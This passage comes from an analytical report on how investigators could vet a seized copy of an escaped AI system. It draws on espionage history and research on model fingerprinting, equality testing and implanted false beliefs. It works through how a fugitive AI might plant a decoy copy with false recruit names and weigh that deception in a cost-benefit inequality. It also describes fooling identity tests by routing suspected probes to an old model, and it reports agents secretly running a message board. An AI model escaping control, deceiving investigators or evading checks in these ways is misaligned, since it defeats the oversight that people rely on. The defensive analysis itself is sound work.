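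Cuba planted false sources on a larger scale. Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected in June 1987 by driving from Czechoslovakia to Vienna. Anderson and Van Atta's *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War* reported his claim that nearly every spy the CIA had recruited in Cuba since the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion was really working for Fidel Castro. One former US counterintelligence expert told the Miami Herald that Aspillaga himself might be misleading the Americans. But Cuba had already confirmed part of his story. The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim* reported that ten self-described Cuban agents held a press conference that July to explain how they had fooled the CIA.

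Castro had good reason to exaggerate this success. Still, the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* reports that Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, counted nearly 100 false recruits in Cuba, East Germany and the Soviet Union. The public accounts of the Cuban case describe the false information that reached the CIA but not the true information that Cuba gave up. The case is therefore good evidence that a service can run many plants for decades, but poor evidence of how much true information it must give up to do so.

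More is known about what the KGB gave up to plant Aleksandr Zhomov, the dangle who helped to protect Aldrich Ames. According to Orleans, Zhomov gave the CIA a complete and accurate list of the agents it had lost in Moscow in 1985 and 1986, and told it what had happened to each. He also warned that the KGB was about to send the CIA a series of false volunteers, which it did over the next few months. The KGB gave up less than it seemed to, because it had already arrested everyone on the list, and the false volunteers took up most of the CIA's Moscow officers' time.

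### Why a good record proves little

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models how a source gains trust and when he benefits from abusing it. A listener has to decide whether to rely on a source who may be a friend or an enemy, and can judge him only by what he does. The source advises on a series of decisions of varying importance, and after each one the listener finds out whether the advice was right. A friend tells the truth. An enemy wants the listener to go wrong, but loses his influence if the listener catches him in a lie.

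The enemy therefore compares what he could gain by lying now with what he could gain by lying later. Suppose he expects three questions, on which a successful lie would be worth 1, 2 and 50. If he lies on the first, he gains 1 and loses his chance at the 50. So he answers the first two truthfully, exactly as a friend would, and lies on the third.

For this reason, a good record on small leads is weak evidence about the most important lead. Suppose the police check four minor leads from a seized copy and all four are correct. If the copy is genuine but its notes are slightly out of date, so that each lead is right 90% of the time, the probability of getting all four right is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If the copy is a plant and the live system chose those leads because they would prove correct, the probability is close to 1. The perfect record is therefore about 1.5 times as likely with a plant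 as with a genuine copy.

Four correct leads would still make a careless plant unlikely, because a plant whose leads were right only half the time would get all four right with a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. They do not help against a patient plant. This is one reason to ask what the other side gave up by providing the information, as in Heuer's cost accounting, as well as how often the source was right.

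Masterman's experience suggests that the model may even overestimate how much trust an agent loses after a lie. The British several times used agents to suggest that an invasion of Norway was coming, and they expected to lose the agents when no invasion came. They usually kept them, because the Germans decided that the plan had changed or that dummy landing craft had fooled an honest agent. On another occasion the British deliberately ran an agent badly so that the Germans would notice, but the Germans went on trusting him. Police who found a false name in a seized copy's notes could likewise explain it away by assuming that the notes were old.

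The police can choose which leads they act on. Atakan et al. (2020) distinguish cases where an adviser sets the stakes from cases where the person taking the advice sets them, such as an investor who decides how much to save before asking how to invest it. The police could start with leads that would do little harm if false, but a hostile source has the least reason to lie about those.

Sobel's source can wait to hear what the listener asks, but whoever plants a server has to write the list of names before the police find it, which helps the police. Suppose six of the twenty names in the invented case are false and the police check five at random. The chance that all five are true is 2,002 in 15,504, or about 13%, so the police would probably find at least one false name. The live system would do much better if it could guess which names the police would check first, and it may well be able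 to, since investigators often start with the people who are easiest to find.

### When a plant would pay

The live system would have to decide whether a plant was worth the price. The main considerations fit into a simple inequality. A plant pays if

pV > kc + E

where p is the chance that investigators believe it, V is the value to the system of what it protects by deceiving them, k is the number of true leads it gives away, c is the cost of each lead, and E is the cost of exposing the weights.

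Suppose, using invented figures in arbitrary units, that sending the police after the wrong people is worth 100 to the system, and that it gives up four real recruits worth 5 each. If there is a 0.3 chance that the police believe the list, the expected gain is 0.3 × 100 = 30, and the loss from giving up the recruits is 4 × 5 = 20. The plant is then worthwhile only if the loss from exposing the weights is less than 10.

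Giving up more recruits would presumably make the list more convincing. But the AI loses 5 for each one, so another is worth adding only if it raises the chance of being believed by more than 5 ÷ 100, or 0.05. The loss might be much smaller than 5 if the people named had already stopped helping, much as the KGB could name agents it had already arrested without losing much.

The chance of being believed is hard to estimate. According to Masterman, the Germans rarely recruited the suitable people the British put in their way. They preferred agents they had discovered themselves, partly because a German intelligence officer's standing depended on his own agents. Similarly, Wise thought SHOCKER succeeded because the Soviets believed they had found Cassidy themselves and so didn't suspect that the FBI had planted him. Police who had traced a server through weeks of detective work might trust it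 more than an informer who walked in with the same list.

The British could also check whether their lies were working, because they were intercepting German wireless messages. Even so, they were too cautious for much of the war. They feared that other German spies in Britain could contradict the false reports, but there were none. An AI system that couldn't monitor the police investigation would have to guess whether a planted copy would be believed, and it might decide against a plant that would have worked.

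The inequality also leaves out what the system loses if the plant fails. The CIA chose to deal with Zhomov partly because, if he was a plant, his reports would still show what the KGB wanted to mislead the agency about. A discredited list could similarly show the police whom the system wanted out of the way. Suppose the system counts this as a loss of 10. Since the plant fails 70% of the time, this adds 7 to the expected loss. In the case above where the system gives up less, the total rises from 25 to 32, which exceeds the expected gain of 30, so the plant is no longer worthwhile.

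But a failed plant might also help the system, since it would waste police time and could make the police distrust the next copy they found, even a genuine one. If this was worth 10 to the system, it would exactly cancel the extra loss. Small changes to invented numbers can reverse the answer, so the inequality can't be used to predict what a real system would do. It is more useful for seeing which facts about a case would make a plant more or less attractive. Investigators can partly work out one of these facts, which is how much the system would lose by exposing the weights.

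### What the weights would give away

With the weights, investigators could run the copy on their own machines, measure what it can do and see how it behaves in situations they had set up. If the live system used the same weights, much of what they learned would also apply to it. They might discover that it was worse at breaking into computers than they had feared, or that it reliably fell for a certain kind of trap. Giving away this information is a serious drawback, and probably the best reason to doubt that a system would plant a full copy of itself.

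The KGB had a similar worry about using its own staff officers as dangles. It avoided doing so because they knew how it worked from the inside and could do enormous damage if they really defected to the CIA. According to Orleans, many CIA officers came to assume that the KGB would never use one. Then it sent Zhomov, a staff officer with ten years' service. Ames had probably told the KGB about the CIA's assumption. Investigators who assumed that no AI system would ever hand over its own weights could be fooled in the same way.

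Exposing the weights may not give much away anyway. If the live system still uses the model it escaped with, its developer already has those weights and can give the police a reference copy, so the police would learn almost nothing new about the model from a planted copy. They would learn a lot only if the live system has changed since it escaped, for example through further training. Even then, the system could keep its current weights secret by planting an older version.

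An AI system also gives up less by planting a copy once the police have seized a genuine one, because another copy with the same weights adds little to what they know. In the earlier example, planting a copy was not worthwhile when exposing the weights meant a loss of 20. If that loss drops to zero, the expected gain of 30 exceeds the remaining loss of 20, and planting becomes worthwhile. Other things being equal, the police therefore have more reason to suspect the second copy they find than the first.

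The system could also leave notes without any weights. Including the weights would make sense only if a working copy raised the chance of the police believing the notes by more than E ÷ V. That threshold is 0.05 if the loss from exposing the weights is 5, and 0.2 if the loss is 20. An increase of 0.2 is a lot to expect from a copy that may just repeat what is in the notes, so a planted server may well contain only text.

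### A copy that does not know it is a plant

The British once used a corpse instead of a live agent, as Norman Holmes Pearson recalls in the foreword to Masterman's book. They put false messages on the body, which washed up on the Spanish coast, where the Germans could have it examined but could not question it. The messages convinced the Germans that the next Allied invasion in the Mediterranean would be in Sardinia, when it was really in Sicily.

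Living agents are less dependable. *Double Agent Snow* describes how the British kept doubting the loyalty of the first agent in the Double-Cross network. They stopped using him in 1941, and he spent the rest of the war in jail. Another source, codenamed Artist, was a German intelligence officer who had guessed that one of the main double agents was working for Britain. A month before the Normandy landings, the Germans lured him out of Portugal and took him to Germany, and the British feared that he would reveal enough under interrogation to ruin the deception.

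An unwitting plant would avoid this danger, because a copy that sincerely believed a false list would have no plot to confess. Editing the notes might be enough to produce such a copy, and experimenters have also trained false beliefs into models. The live system would lose very little when the police seized the copy, since it could keep running and make another. Some AI agents have risked their own tasks to help a group, but an unwitting copy would not have to agree to the plan.

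Ignorance would make the copy less predictable, though. If it had the same goals as the live system, it would want to protect the people on the list, because it would think they were real recruits. This could make the deception more convincing, since the police might trust the names more if they had struggled to get them. But the copy might also try to protect the recruits by claiming that the list was forged, without knowing that this was true.

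The copy could also reveal true things that the live system had not thought to remove. Masterman insisted that each double agent have an officer who knew every detail of his case, because one forgotten remark from months before could give him away. A live system could not supervise a copy in a police laboratory this way, so it would have to anticipate every useful question.

### The case for an ordinary explanation

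A seized copy is much easier to explain as a stale backup than as a plant. A system that wanted to survive would probably keep copies of itself in several places and neglect some of them, and the police would eventually find one. To plant a copy, the system would also have to be able to deceive the police, decide that the deception was worth what it would give up, and get them to seize the server without becoming suspicious. Most seized copies would therefore probably be genuine, even if some systems did plant copies.

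However, a plant is meant to be found, so plants would make up a larger share of the servers the police seized than of all the servers the system used. Suppose a system has 50 ordinary backup servers and the police find one in ten of them. It also plants one server and makes sure they find it. Only about 2% of its 51 servers are plants, but the police seize five ordinary servers and one plant, so about 17% of their haul is planted. If there is only a one in ten chance that the system planted anything, the chance that any particular seized server is a plant falls to just under 2%.

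These figures depend heavily on how well the system hides. If the police could find only one in fifty of its ordinary servers, they would expect to seize one ordinary server for every plant. A careless system leaves backups where they are easy to find, so finding one is not very surprising. The police should be more suspicious of an easily found server when the system has hidden its other machines very well, although even a careful system presumably makes mistakes, such as forgetting to pay a hosting bill.

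## Is the copy current, and does it match the system still running?

Even if nobody planted the server, the police still need to know how old the copy is and whether the live system runs on the same model.

### How old is the copy?

A copy's weights, software and notes may come from different times. The weights are the easiest part to date if the developer kept good records. A file hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. With a modern hash function, changing a single number in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. If the seized weights have the same hash as a version in the developer's records, they are identical to that version and have not changed since the developer saved it.

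Some developers also sign their releases with a secret key, attaching a code that anyone can check with the matching public key. The signature helps if the live system breaks into a website and replaces the published hash with the hash of its own altered weights, because the system could not produce a valid signature without stealing the secret key.

A matching hash identifies the version but doesn't show when anyone last used it. A different hash may have a harmless cause, such as converting the weights to another file format or quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. Specialists with a reference copy can compare the weights directly. Rounding can change a weight only by a small, known amount, so a bigger difference means that somebody trained or edited the model. Finding out how this affected the copy's beliefs is harder, but specialists can also compare the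 two models' internal activity to investigate.

If the hash matches nothing, the police can estimate the age of the weights from the latest events the model can answer questions about. They would cut the copy off from its notes and the internet, then ask it about things from each month that nobody could have guessed, such as football scores. For example, if it got 80% of the questions right for events up to January 2026, 40% for February and March, and almost none after that, its training data would probably end in the spring.

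Testing a model on football scores establishes the earliest date its training text could end more firmly than the latest. A model that reliably gives March's scores must have learned from text written in March or later. One that doesn't give April's scores may still have been trained on text from April that left out football, or it may be withholding the scores.

Asking the copy for its cut-off date is much less useful, because it may repeat whatever date its developer trained it to give. Even an accurate date can mislead, because it usually refers to the newest text in the training data. People go on writing about an event for years, so the data contains little about the last few months before the cut-off. The effective cut-off, after which the model has almost no information, may therefore be months earlier than the stated one. It may also vary by subject, for example if the developer collected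 news until March but scientific papers only until the previous autumn.

Documentation can also be wrong. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found overwhelming statistical evidence that one version of Pythia, a family of open models, had been trained on a different version of its dataset than its documentation stated. Researchers commonly used that model to study how training works.

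The software and notes need separate dates. If the scaffolding uses a program library that came out in July, somebody must have assembled the scaffolding in July or later. A note that correctly gives a share price from 3 October must date from that day or later, although the line above it could be much older. A computer's file dates are weaker evidence because anyone who controls the machine can change them. Finding weights from March, software from July and notes from October is no reason for suspicion, since a system can run on the same weights for months while its notes pile up.

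### What happens to the list after the raid

Even a list accurate on the night of the raid loses value once the live system has detected the seizure. When Anatoliy Golitsyn defected in Helsinki in December 1961, the KGB ordered its officers to cancel all meetings with field agents because it feared he could identify them. A CIA officer who watched one of the meeting places the following week might well have seen nobody, even if Golitsyn had described it correctly.

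A live system could learn of a seizure within minutes, when the server stopped responding. It could then change passwords, cancel meetings and warn its recruits. Other information would stay useful for longer, since a recruit cannot undo a payment that a bank has already recorded. The police would therefore have reason to use the passwords and meeting times first, but would also have the least time to check them.

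The delay also makes a failed lead harder to interpret. Suppose an unwarned recruit on a genuine list misses a planned meeting 20% of the time, and a person falsely named on a planted list never turns up. An empty meeting place is then five times as likely if the list is a plant as if it is genuine. But if the live system has had time to warn its recruits, and 90% of them stay away, the ratio falls to 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, and the police would learn almost nothing from an empty meeting place.

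### Comparing answers

The police cannot hash weights on a machine they cannot reach, but they may be able to send the live system questions, perhaps through the account of a recruit who has agreed to help. They could then ask the copy the same questions and compare the answers.

Comparing one answer from the copy with one from the running system proves little, because the same model can answer the same question in several ways. The police have to compare how often each answer comes up in the two systems, which statisticians call a two-sample test.

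Suppose the police ask both systems to name a good place to hide a key. The copy answers "under a flowerpot" in 70 replies out of 100, and the live system in 50 out of 100. Across both systems the share is 60%, so the difference, measured against the variation that chance would produce, is

z = (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ √(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.9

If the two systems were equally likely to give this answer, a gap this large would appear only about once in 250 comparisons. With the same percentages but only 20 replies from each system, z is about 1.3. A gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in five, so the result wouldn't show whether the systems differ.

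Most replies are too long and varied to count in this way. Researchers often use a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which depends on how alike the replies are:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

P is the range of replies the copy gives, and Q is the range the live system gives. The symbols x and x′ are two replies from the copy, and y and y′ are two from the live system. The function k scores how alike two replies are, and E is the average over many pairs. The formula adds the average similarity among the copy's replies to the average similarity among the live system's, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups. The result is zero if both systems produce the same range of replies.

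In the flowerpot case, suppose there is only one other answer, and let k be 1 when two replies agree and 0 when they do not. Two replies from the copy agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The probability is 0.5 both for two replies from the live system and for one reply from each. The formula gives 0.58 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.08. Even identical systems seldom give exactly zero in real samples, so investigators pool the two sets of replies, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split gives a result at least as large as the original.

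### What the tests can detect

Much of the research on such tests responds to a commercial problem. Companies sell access to models through an API, an interface that takes a customer's prompt and returns text. The customer can't see which model produced the text, so a company could save money by quietly substituting a cheaper one.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample problem. They asked models to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia text and compared the replies token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). With an average of ten replies per prompt and the false-alarm rate set at 5%, their MMD test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been quantised or altered to leave a hidden mark in their text. Power is the chance that a test detects a real difference.

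If the police had a test with those error rates, a failure would be stronger evidence that the live system differed from the copy than a pass would be that the two matched. A failure would be about 15 times as likely if they differed as if they matched (77 ÷ 5), while a pass would be only about four times as likely if they matched as if they differed (95 ÷ 23).

The test could also detect further training, which matters because a live system might retrain itself. Gao and colleagues trained one model on 1,000 extra examples. After 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the extra examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It distinguished almost every pair of different models every time, but it distinguished some pairs within Meta's Llama family only about 75% of the time. A live system that had moved to the next release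 of its own model would be similarly hard to distinguish from the seized copy.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that ran Llama models, and 11 gave a different range of replies than the weights Meta had published. Some were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been. This does not prove that those companies had swapped models. Perplexity's replies, for example, were less varied than they should have been, which a change of settings might explain.

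A service that is trying to avoid detection is harder to test. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the MMD test did little better than chance when only 20% of replies came from the quantised version and the rest from the original. Their results on smaller models were also weaker than those of Gao and colleagues, with the test detecting quantisation less than 20% of the time even without mixing. Comparing single answers with randomness switched off failed too. Over 100 questions, the outputs from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own machines, probably because of hardware and software differences.

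Cai and colleagues also describe how a dishonest company can recognise questions that look like a test and send only those to the genuine model. A live system that had moved to a newer model could likewise keep the old one running to answer anyone who might be the police. The copy would then match every reply, although the system did its real work with the newer model. The police could make this harder by hiding their test questions in ordinary conversation, but they would not know whether it had worked.

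Cai and colleagues thought secure hardware offered the strongest protection, because it can certify which program and weights a machine is running. But the operator has to agree to use it, and a fugitive system is unlikely to agree.

### Same weights, different behaviour

Two systems with identical weights can also behave very differently if their instructions or memories differ. The live system may have received new instructions last week to answer every message in one line. Or it may have noted that a particular recruit has started asking odd questions. It would then evade him, while the copy, whose notes end before that entry, would answer him openly.

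Instructions can change what a model says it is. Cai and colleagues told three models from other companies that they were Llama, made by Meta, and the models then identified themselves correctly much less often. Without that instruction, they usually gave the right family name, but their answers about details such as their size were almost useless.

The police should compare the live system with the copy under many instructions, notes and settings, and conclude that the weights differ only if none of these produces similar replies. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test of this kind. It suits the police because it requires the weights of only one model, plus the prompts and the other model's replies.

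The test gives each reply a score for how surprising it is to the model whose weights the investigator has:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

A reply is surprising if the model would have given its words a low probability. The investigator adjusts the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is, until the batch's scores balance around zero. This removes most of the effect of ordinary settings, which tend to shift all the replies together. The investigator then counts the replies that still score above 3 and compares that count with those from the known model under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations.

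With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged services that had made no substitution no more than 6.9% of the time, across 26 services. When another model supplied 10% of the replies, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials. But in one trial the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's platform with ordinary settings. The test never detected this substitute when it supplied 10% of the replies, and detected it only 7% of the time when it supplied 25%. When a different company ran that previous release, the test detected it 69% of the time when it supplied 10% of the replies.

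The police face a similar problem, since a fugitive system might well upgrade from one release to the next. A complete switch might not be much easier to detect, because fitting the temperature to the whole batch could hide some of the difference.

Allowing for more instructions and notes also makes it more likely that a different model will resemble one of the configurations the police accept as a possible match. In *API-TAIL*, two older text-based tests detected none of the 10% substitutions once the company had adjusted them to allow for the same range of settings. The company compared its own product with its own versions of the older tests, so the product's advantage may be smaller than it looks.

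### Relatives and fingerprints

If the copy and the live system don't match, they may still be closely related. Somebody, perhaps the live system itself, could have trained the original model further. Much of what the police learned about the copy's abilities might then still apply to the live system.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tested whether one model descends from another by checking whether their outputs are more alike than those of unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the links they reported were real, and they found 80% to 90% of the links that existed. The largest model had 4 billion weights, far fewer than the leading systems are thought to have.

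However, Kuditipudi and colleagues found that two models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant, so similar outputs are not always a sign of descent. Their test avoids this problem by using the order in which the original model saw its training examples. A model tends to perform slightly better on examples it saw later in training. Developers usually shuffle their examples, so an unrelated model should not perform better on the same ones.

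Researchers tried a test of descent on more than 40 models made by further training an original. In all but six cases, an unrelated model would have had at most about a one in 100 million chance of producing such a strong result. That is very good evidence of descent, but the developer has to supply its training records, and the investigator has to give the other model at least 100,000 tokens of training text, which a live system would probably notice.

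Fingerprinting needs far fewer questions. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), a tool called LLMmap can use eight carefully chosen questions to identify which of 42 model versions is answering, with over 95% accuracy. But it chooses from a list, and a fugitive system that had retrained itself would not be on it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) combined LLMmap with the test of Gao and colleagues to check unofficial resellers of well-known models. It warns that passing the Gao test doesn't certify that a seller is honest, since the test covers only the replies the investigator collected.

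The police would also want to know whether the live system had changed since they compared it with the copy. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes how to detect such changes by finding prompts on which even a tiny change to a model greatly alters its output, then repeating those prompts at intervals. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest one that relies on text alone. If the replies changed a week after the raid, the earlier comparison might be out of date, though a new set of instructions to the model could also change the replies.

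### When the police have only intercepted messages

The police may be unable to query the live system and might have only some messages it sent to recruits, without the prompts or notes that led to them. They can still calculate how probable each message is under the copy's weights and compare that with its probability under other models, including the reference copy and newer releases.

Small differences in probability compound quickly over a long text. If every token in a 300-token message is 2% more probable under the copy's weights than under another model's, the whole message is 1.02³⁰⁰, or about 380, times as probable. But this only compares the two models, so one of them will still appear to fit better even if the live system uses a third model that the police have not thought of.

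Applying this method to a seized copy is an extrapolation, but Kuditipudi and colleagues tested something similar. They took very small models that wrote children's stories and repeated the last part of their training with the examples in a different order. They then checked whether text from the original was more probable under the original than under the retrained versions. As few as 320 tokens gave strong evidence, with less than a one in 1,000 chance of a result that strong if the text had come from elsewhere. With a model of 7 billion weights and 640 tokens, the typical result was almost as strong, but a quarter of the trials gave weak evidence or none.

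The method failed, even with 32,000 tokens, when somebody had trained the original further on text amounting to 1% of its initial training. The police could probably link intercepted messages to a live system whose weights had not changed, but modest retraining might prevent this.

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a program to tell by style which of eight models from different companies had written a reply. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It was still right 56% of the time after another model had paraphrased the replies and the researchers had removed punctuation and formatting. But accuracy fell to between 61% and 72% for pairs of Llama models, where guessing gives 50%. It was close to chance for Llama models that differed only in having had slightly more of the same extra training.

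If the program is right about each message 61% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 100 messages would be right about 98% of the time. But the errors may well not be independent, because messages to recruits would tend to cover the same subjects in the same tone. Accuracy also depends on the task, and on a new set of prompts it was 88% for creative writing but only 36% when the models had to rewrite a given text. Writing short practical instructions to a recruit, like rewriting, probably leaves little room for style.

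*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) warns that programs of this kind may rely on clues that stop working when conditions change. A live system that knew the police were reading its messages could deliberately make those clues fail, for example by having another model rewrite everything it sent.

### Tracing the agents' posts in 2026

Researchers faced this kind of problem in September 2026, when they tried to find out who was behind the thousands of posts by agents on the German message board. According to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*, the site, a programmers' wiki called DseWiki, had seen about ten edits in 20 years before the agents arrived in May.

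The researchers relied mostly on circumstantial clues. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that about half the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI, and that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure computing service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI employees had also visited the site after the activity. The agents' posts dealt with technical questions like those AI companies use to test their models, according to Eastern Eye's *What happens when AI agents learn to hide from humans?*

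Usernames are weak evidence, because agents had posed as Epoch AI's staff. The use of computers rented from Microsoft is also weak evidence, because many other companies rent them. The employees' visits were better evidence because an outsider would have found them harder to fake, but employees might also visit a site because they had heard that somebody was using their company's name. Together the clues made OpenAI the most likely source. The company had not confirmed this when the findings came out, but *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it did so within days.

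The search for other sites produced less certain results. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the DseWiki posts to his own AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and phrases. He and other volunteers reported likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Nobody has independently confirmed much of this, and the volunteers could not link most of the sites to any company.

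Shared phrases are particularly weak evidence here because the agents were reading one another's posts. A model from a different company could have found the wiki, picked up the same expressions and used them elsewhere. Police who found phrases the copy often uses in an intercepted message would have to consider that another model might have picked them up too. No company could confirm their conclusion, and confirmation from the live system would be very weak evidence.

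## Have false beliefs or hidden behaviour been put into the copy?

A seized copy may be up to date and closely match the live system but still mislead the police, because somebody has changed what it treats as true or how it behaves in certain situations. If the hash of its weights matches the developer's records, any later tampering must be in the notes, instructions or software. If the hash matches no record, the police need to find out what the change to the weights did.

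Researchers have tested detection methods by altering models and checking whether someone else could find the alteration. Nobody has publicly tried these methods on a model that an AI system altered to deceive investigators, so they may succeed less often on a seized copy.

### Training a false belief into the weights

One way to implant a belief is to train a model further on invented documents that take the falsehood for granted. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used this method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, to teach models 24 false facts, usually one per model. For each fact, the researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. A language model then wrote about 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, for about $80 per fact. The researchers mixed these with as many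 ordinary web pages and trained the target model on the mixture.

Researchers taught a version of Llama with 70 billion weights that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the true figure is 350°F. In the invented case, somebody could write thousands of chat logs, invoices and progress reports in which a particular engineer took money from the AI system in June, then train the copy on them. The copy might then name her even after the police had removed its notes.

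Getting a model to repeat a sentence is easy, so Slocum and colleagues measured how deeply the model held each false belief. They checked whether it used the belief in tasks that only touched on the subject, such as writing software for a smart oven. They also asked for rough estimates that depended on the belief through several steps. For instance, a bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

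Next they challenged the belief. They told the model that somebody had trained it on something false and asked it to answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the belief over four turns of conversation.

Finally, they examined the model's internal activity with probes, which are small programs trained on known examples to tell true statements from false ones by the activity each produces. If a probe classifies an implanted falsehood as true, the model is probably processing it much as it processes real knowledge.

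In these tests, the models used most of the beliefs in related tasks, kept to them when challenged, and sometimes tried to convince the other model that it was wrong. Giving a model more time to think made little difference, and the model changed its mind partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. Putting the same falsehoods in the model's instructions worked less well, because the model often gave them up under pressure. Directly editing particular weights worked badly throughout.

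False beliefs held up much better when the claims were more plausible. One model learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. It used the false law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text. Putting a notice at the top of each document saying that the document was false had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible claims.

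The ordinary probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true. The researchers then trained stricter probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, using a smaller model with 8 billion weights. These caught most of the falsehoods but missed every one about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about recent events before that date.

A recruit's name is a similar kind of claim, since nothing in the training data shows whether a particular engineer took money in June, so a false name may be among the hardest falsehoods to detect. The experiment could overstate the difficulty, though. The researchers had picked surprising news events, so the model already rated the false versions, in which the event never happened, as likely before any training. It would not already rate a story about a bribed engineer as likely.

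### What gave the false facts away

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether conversation could expose an implanted fact. They told each model that it had recently learned something false and asked what it was. The models struggled to answer in one attempt, but did better when a second model, which did not know the subject either, spent four turns helping them work it out. Asking a model whether it had any surprising or unconventional beliefs also revealed the implanted fact in many cases.

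The question worked in large part because of how the researchers' documents were written. The documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, so the models had probably learned to associate the false fact with surprise. Leaving those words out might make the question useless, and Slocum and colleagues advise researchers who build test models to leave them out.

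The training also made models bring up the new subject more. They mentioned the implanted fact about as often when asked for something true they had recently learned as when asked for something false. So the models were reporting what was prominent and had not recognised that the fact was false.

A careful adversary could reduce prominence fairly easily. The researchers did so by putting a short marker at the start of each document and training the models to raise the subject mainly when they saw the marker. Together with the ordinary web pages, this almost eliminated the models' ability to identify the fact unaided, without greatly weakening the belief.

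The question about surprising beliefs would also produce false alarms, since a genuine copy of an escaped AI system would have many surprising things to report. The police could investigate an answer, but it would not show that the belief was false.

### False names in the notes

Editing the memory store is much easier than training a model. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tested something similar. They put a false fact in a labelled part of a model's instructions and counted how often the model acted on it without naming the instructions as its source. The unaltered model did this in only 9% of its answers to simple questions. When it acted on the fact, it nearly always named the source.

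A copy that cites its notes would help the police by showing which answers depend on them. The police could confirm this by removing the notes and asking the same questions again. They could also add a made-up recruit's name to a duplicate's notes. If the duplicate vouches for that recruit as readily as for the others, its confidence is no evidence that the others are real.

Special training can remove this advantage. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, each time with the relevant fact in the instructions, so that it would treat any new fact placed there as its own knowledge. The rate at which it did so rose from 9% to 65% with 100 training facts and to 86% with 10,000. In some answers the trained model made up supporting details and dismissed the true account as outdated. A live system could therefore train a copy once and afterwards change its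 beliefs by editing its instructions, even on the night before a raid.

The implanted beliefs still gave way to a sceptical user more easily than beliefs from direct training did. The model's answers were also more likely to mention where a fact came from if it concerned events after the end of the training data. Both weaknesses would help the police, since recruits' names are likely to be facts from after that date. But Sutradhar and Roger worked with models of only 7 or 8 billion weights, so a larger system might behave differently.

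The researchers also checked which words the model's internal activity pointed towards while it answered. When the unaltered model had a false fact in its instructions, its activity pointed towards words such as "false" and "wrong", while the specially trained model's did not. This check might expose a copy that repeats something it has reason to doubt. It would probably not work for a false name, because even an unaltered copy knows nothing that contradicts the name.

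### Comparing the copy with a reference copy

A reference copy gives the police a better way to find out what further training has done. A model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, its activations, which change from layer to layer. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a single subject shifts the activations even on text about something else.

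To use their method, investigators collect 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text that have nothing to do with the case. They run each piece through both the seized copy and the reference copy, and record the activations for the first five tokens at a layer halfway through the model. They then subtract one set from the other and average the results:

δ(j) = average of [h_copy(j) − h_reference(j)]

Here j is the token's position and h is its list of activations. Differences that depend on a particular text tend to cancel out, leaving the shift that training has added to the copy's activations on almost everything it reads.

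The result is a list of numbers, so investigators have to translate it into words. They write a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, insert the list into the activations at the prompt's last token, and see which words the model predicts next. For one model trained to give risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

Investigators can also exaggerate the shift by adding it to the activations while the model answers unrelated questions. When the researchers did this and asked the same model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks. Investigators can then form a theory about the training and test it by questioning both models.

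Minder and colleagues tried this on 33 altered models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. An AI agent that had the activation results and could send five prompts identified the general aim of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only question the models did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts. On details, the first agent scored at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

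The police might therefore learn that somebody had trained the copy on documents about payments to engineers at one company, but they probably couldn't tell which names were false. True documents about the same payments could leave a very similar trace.

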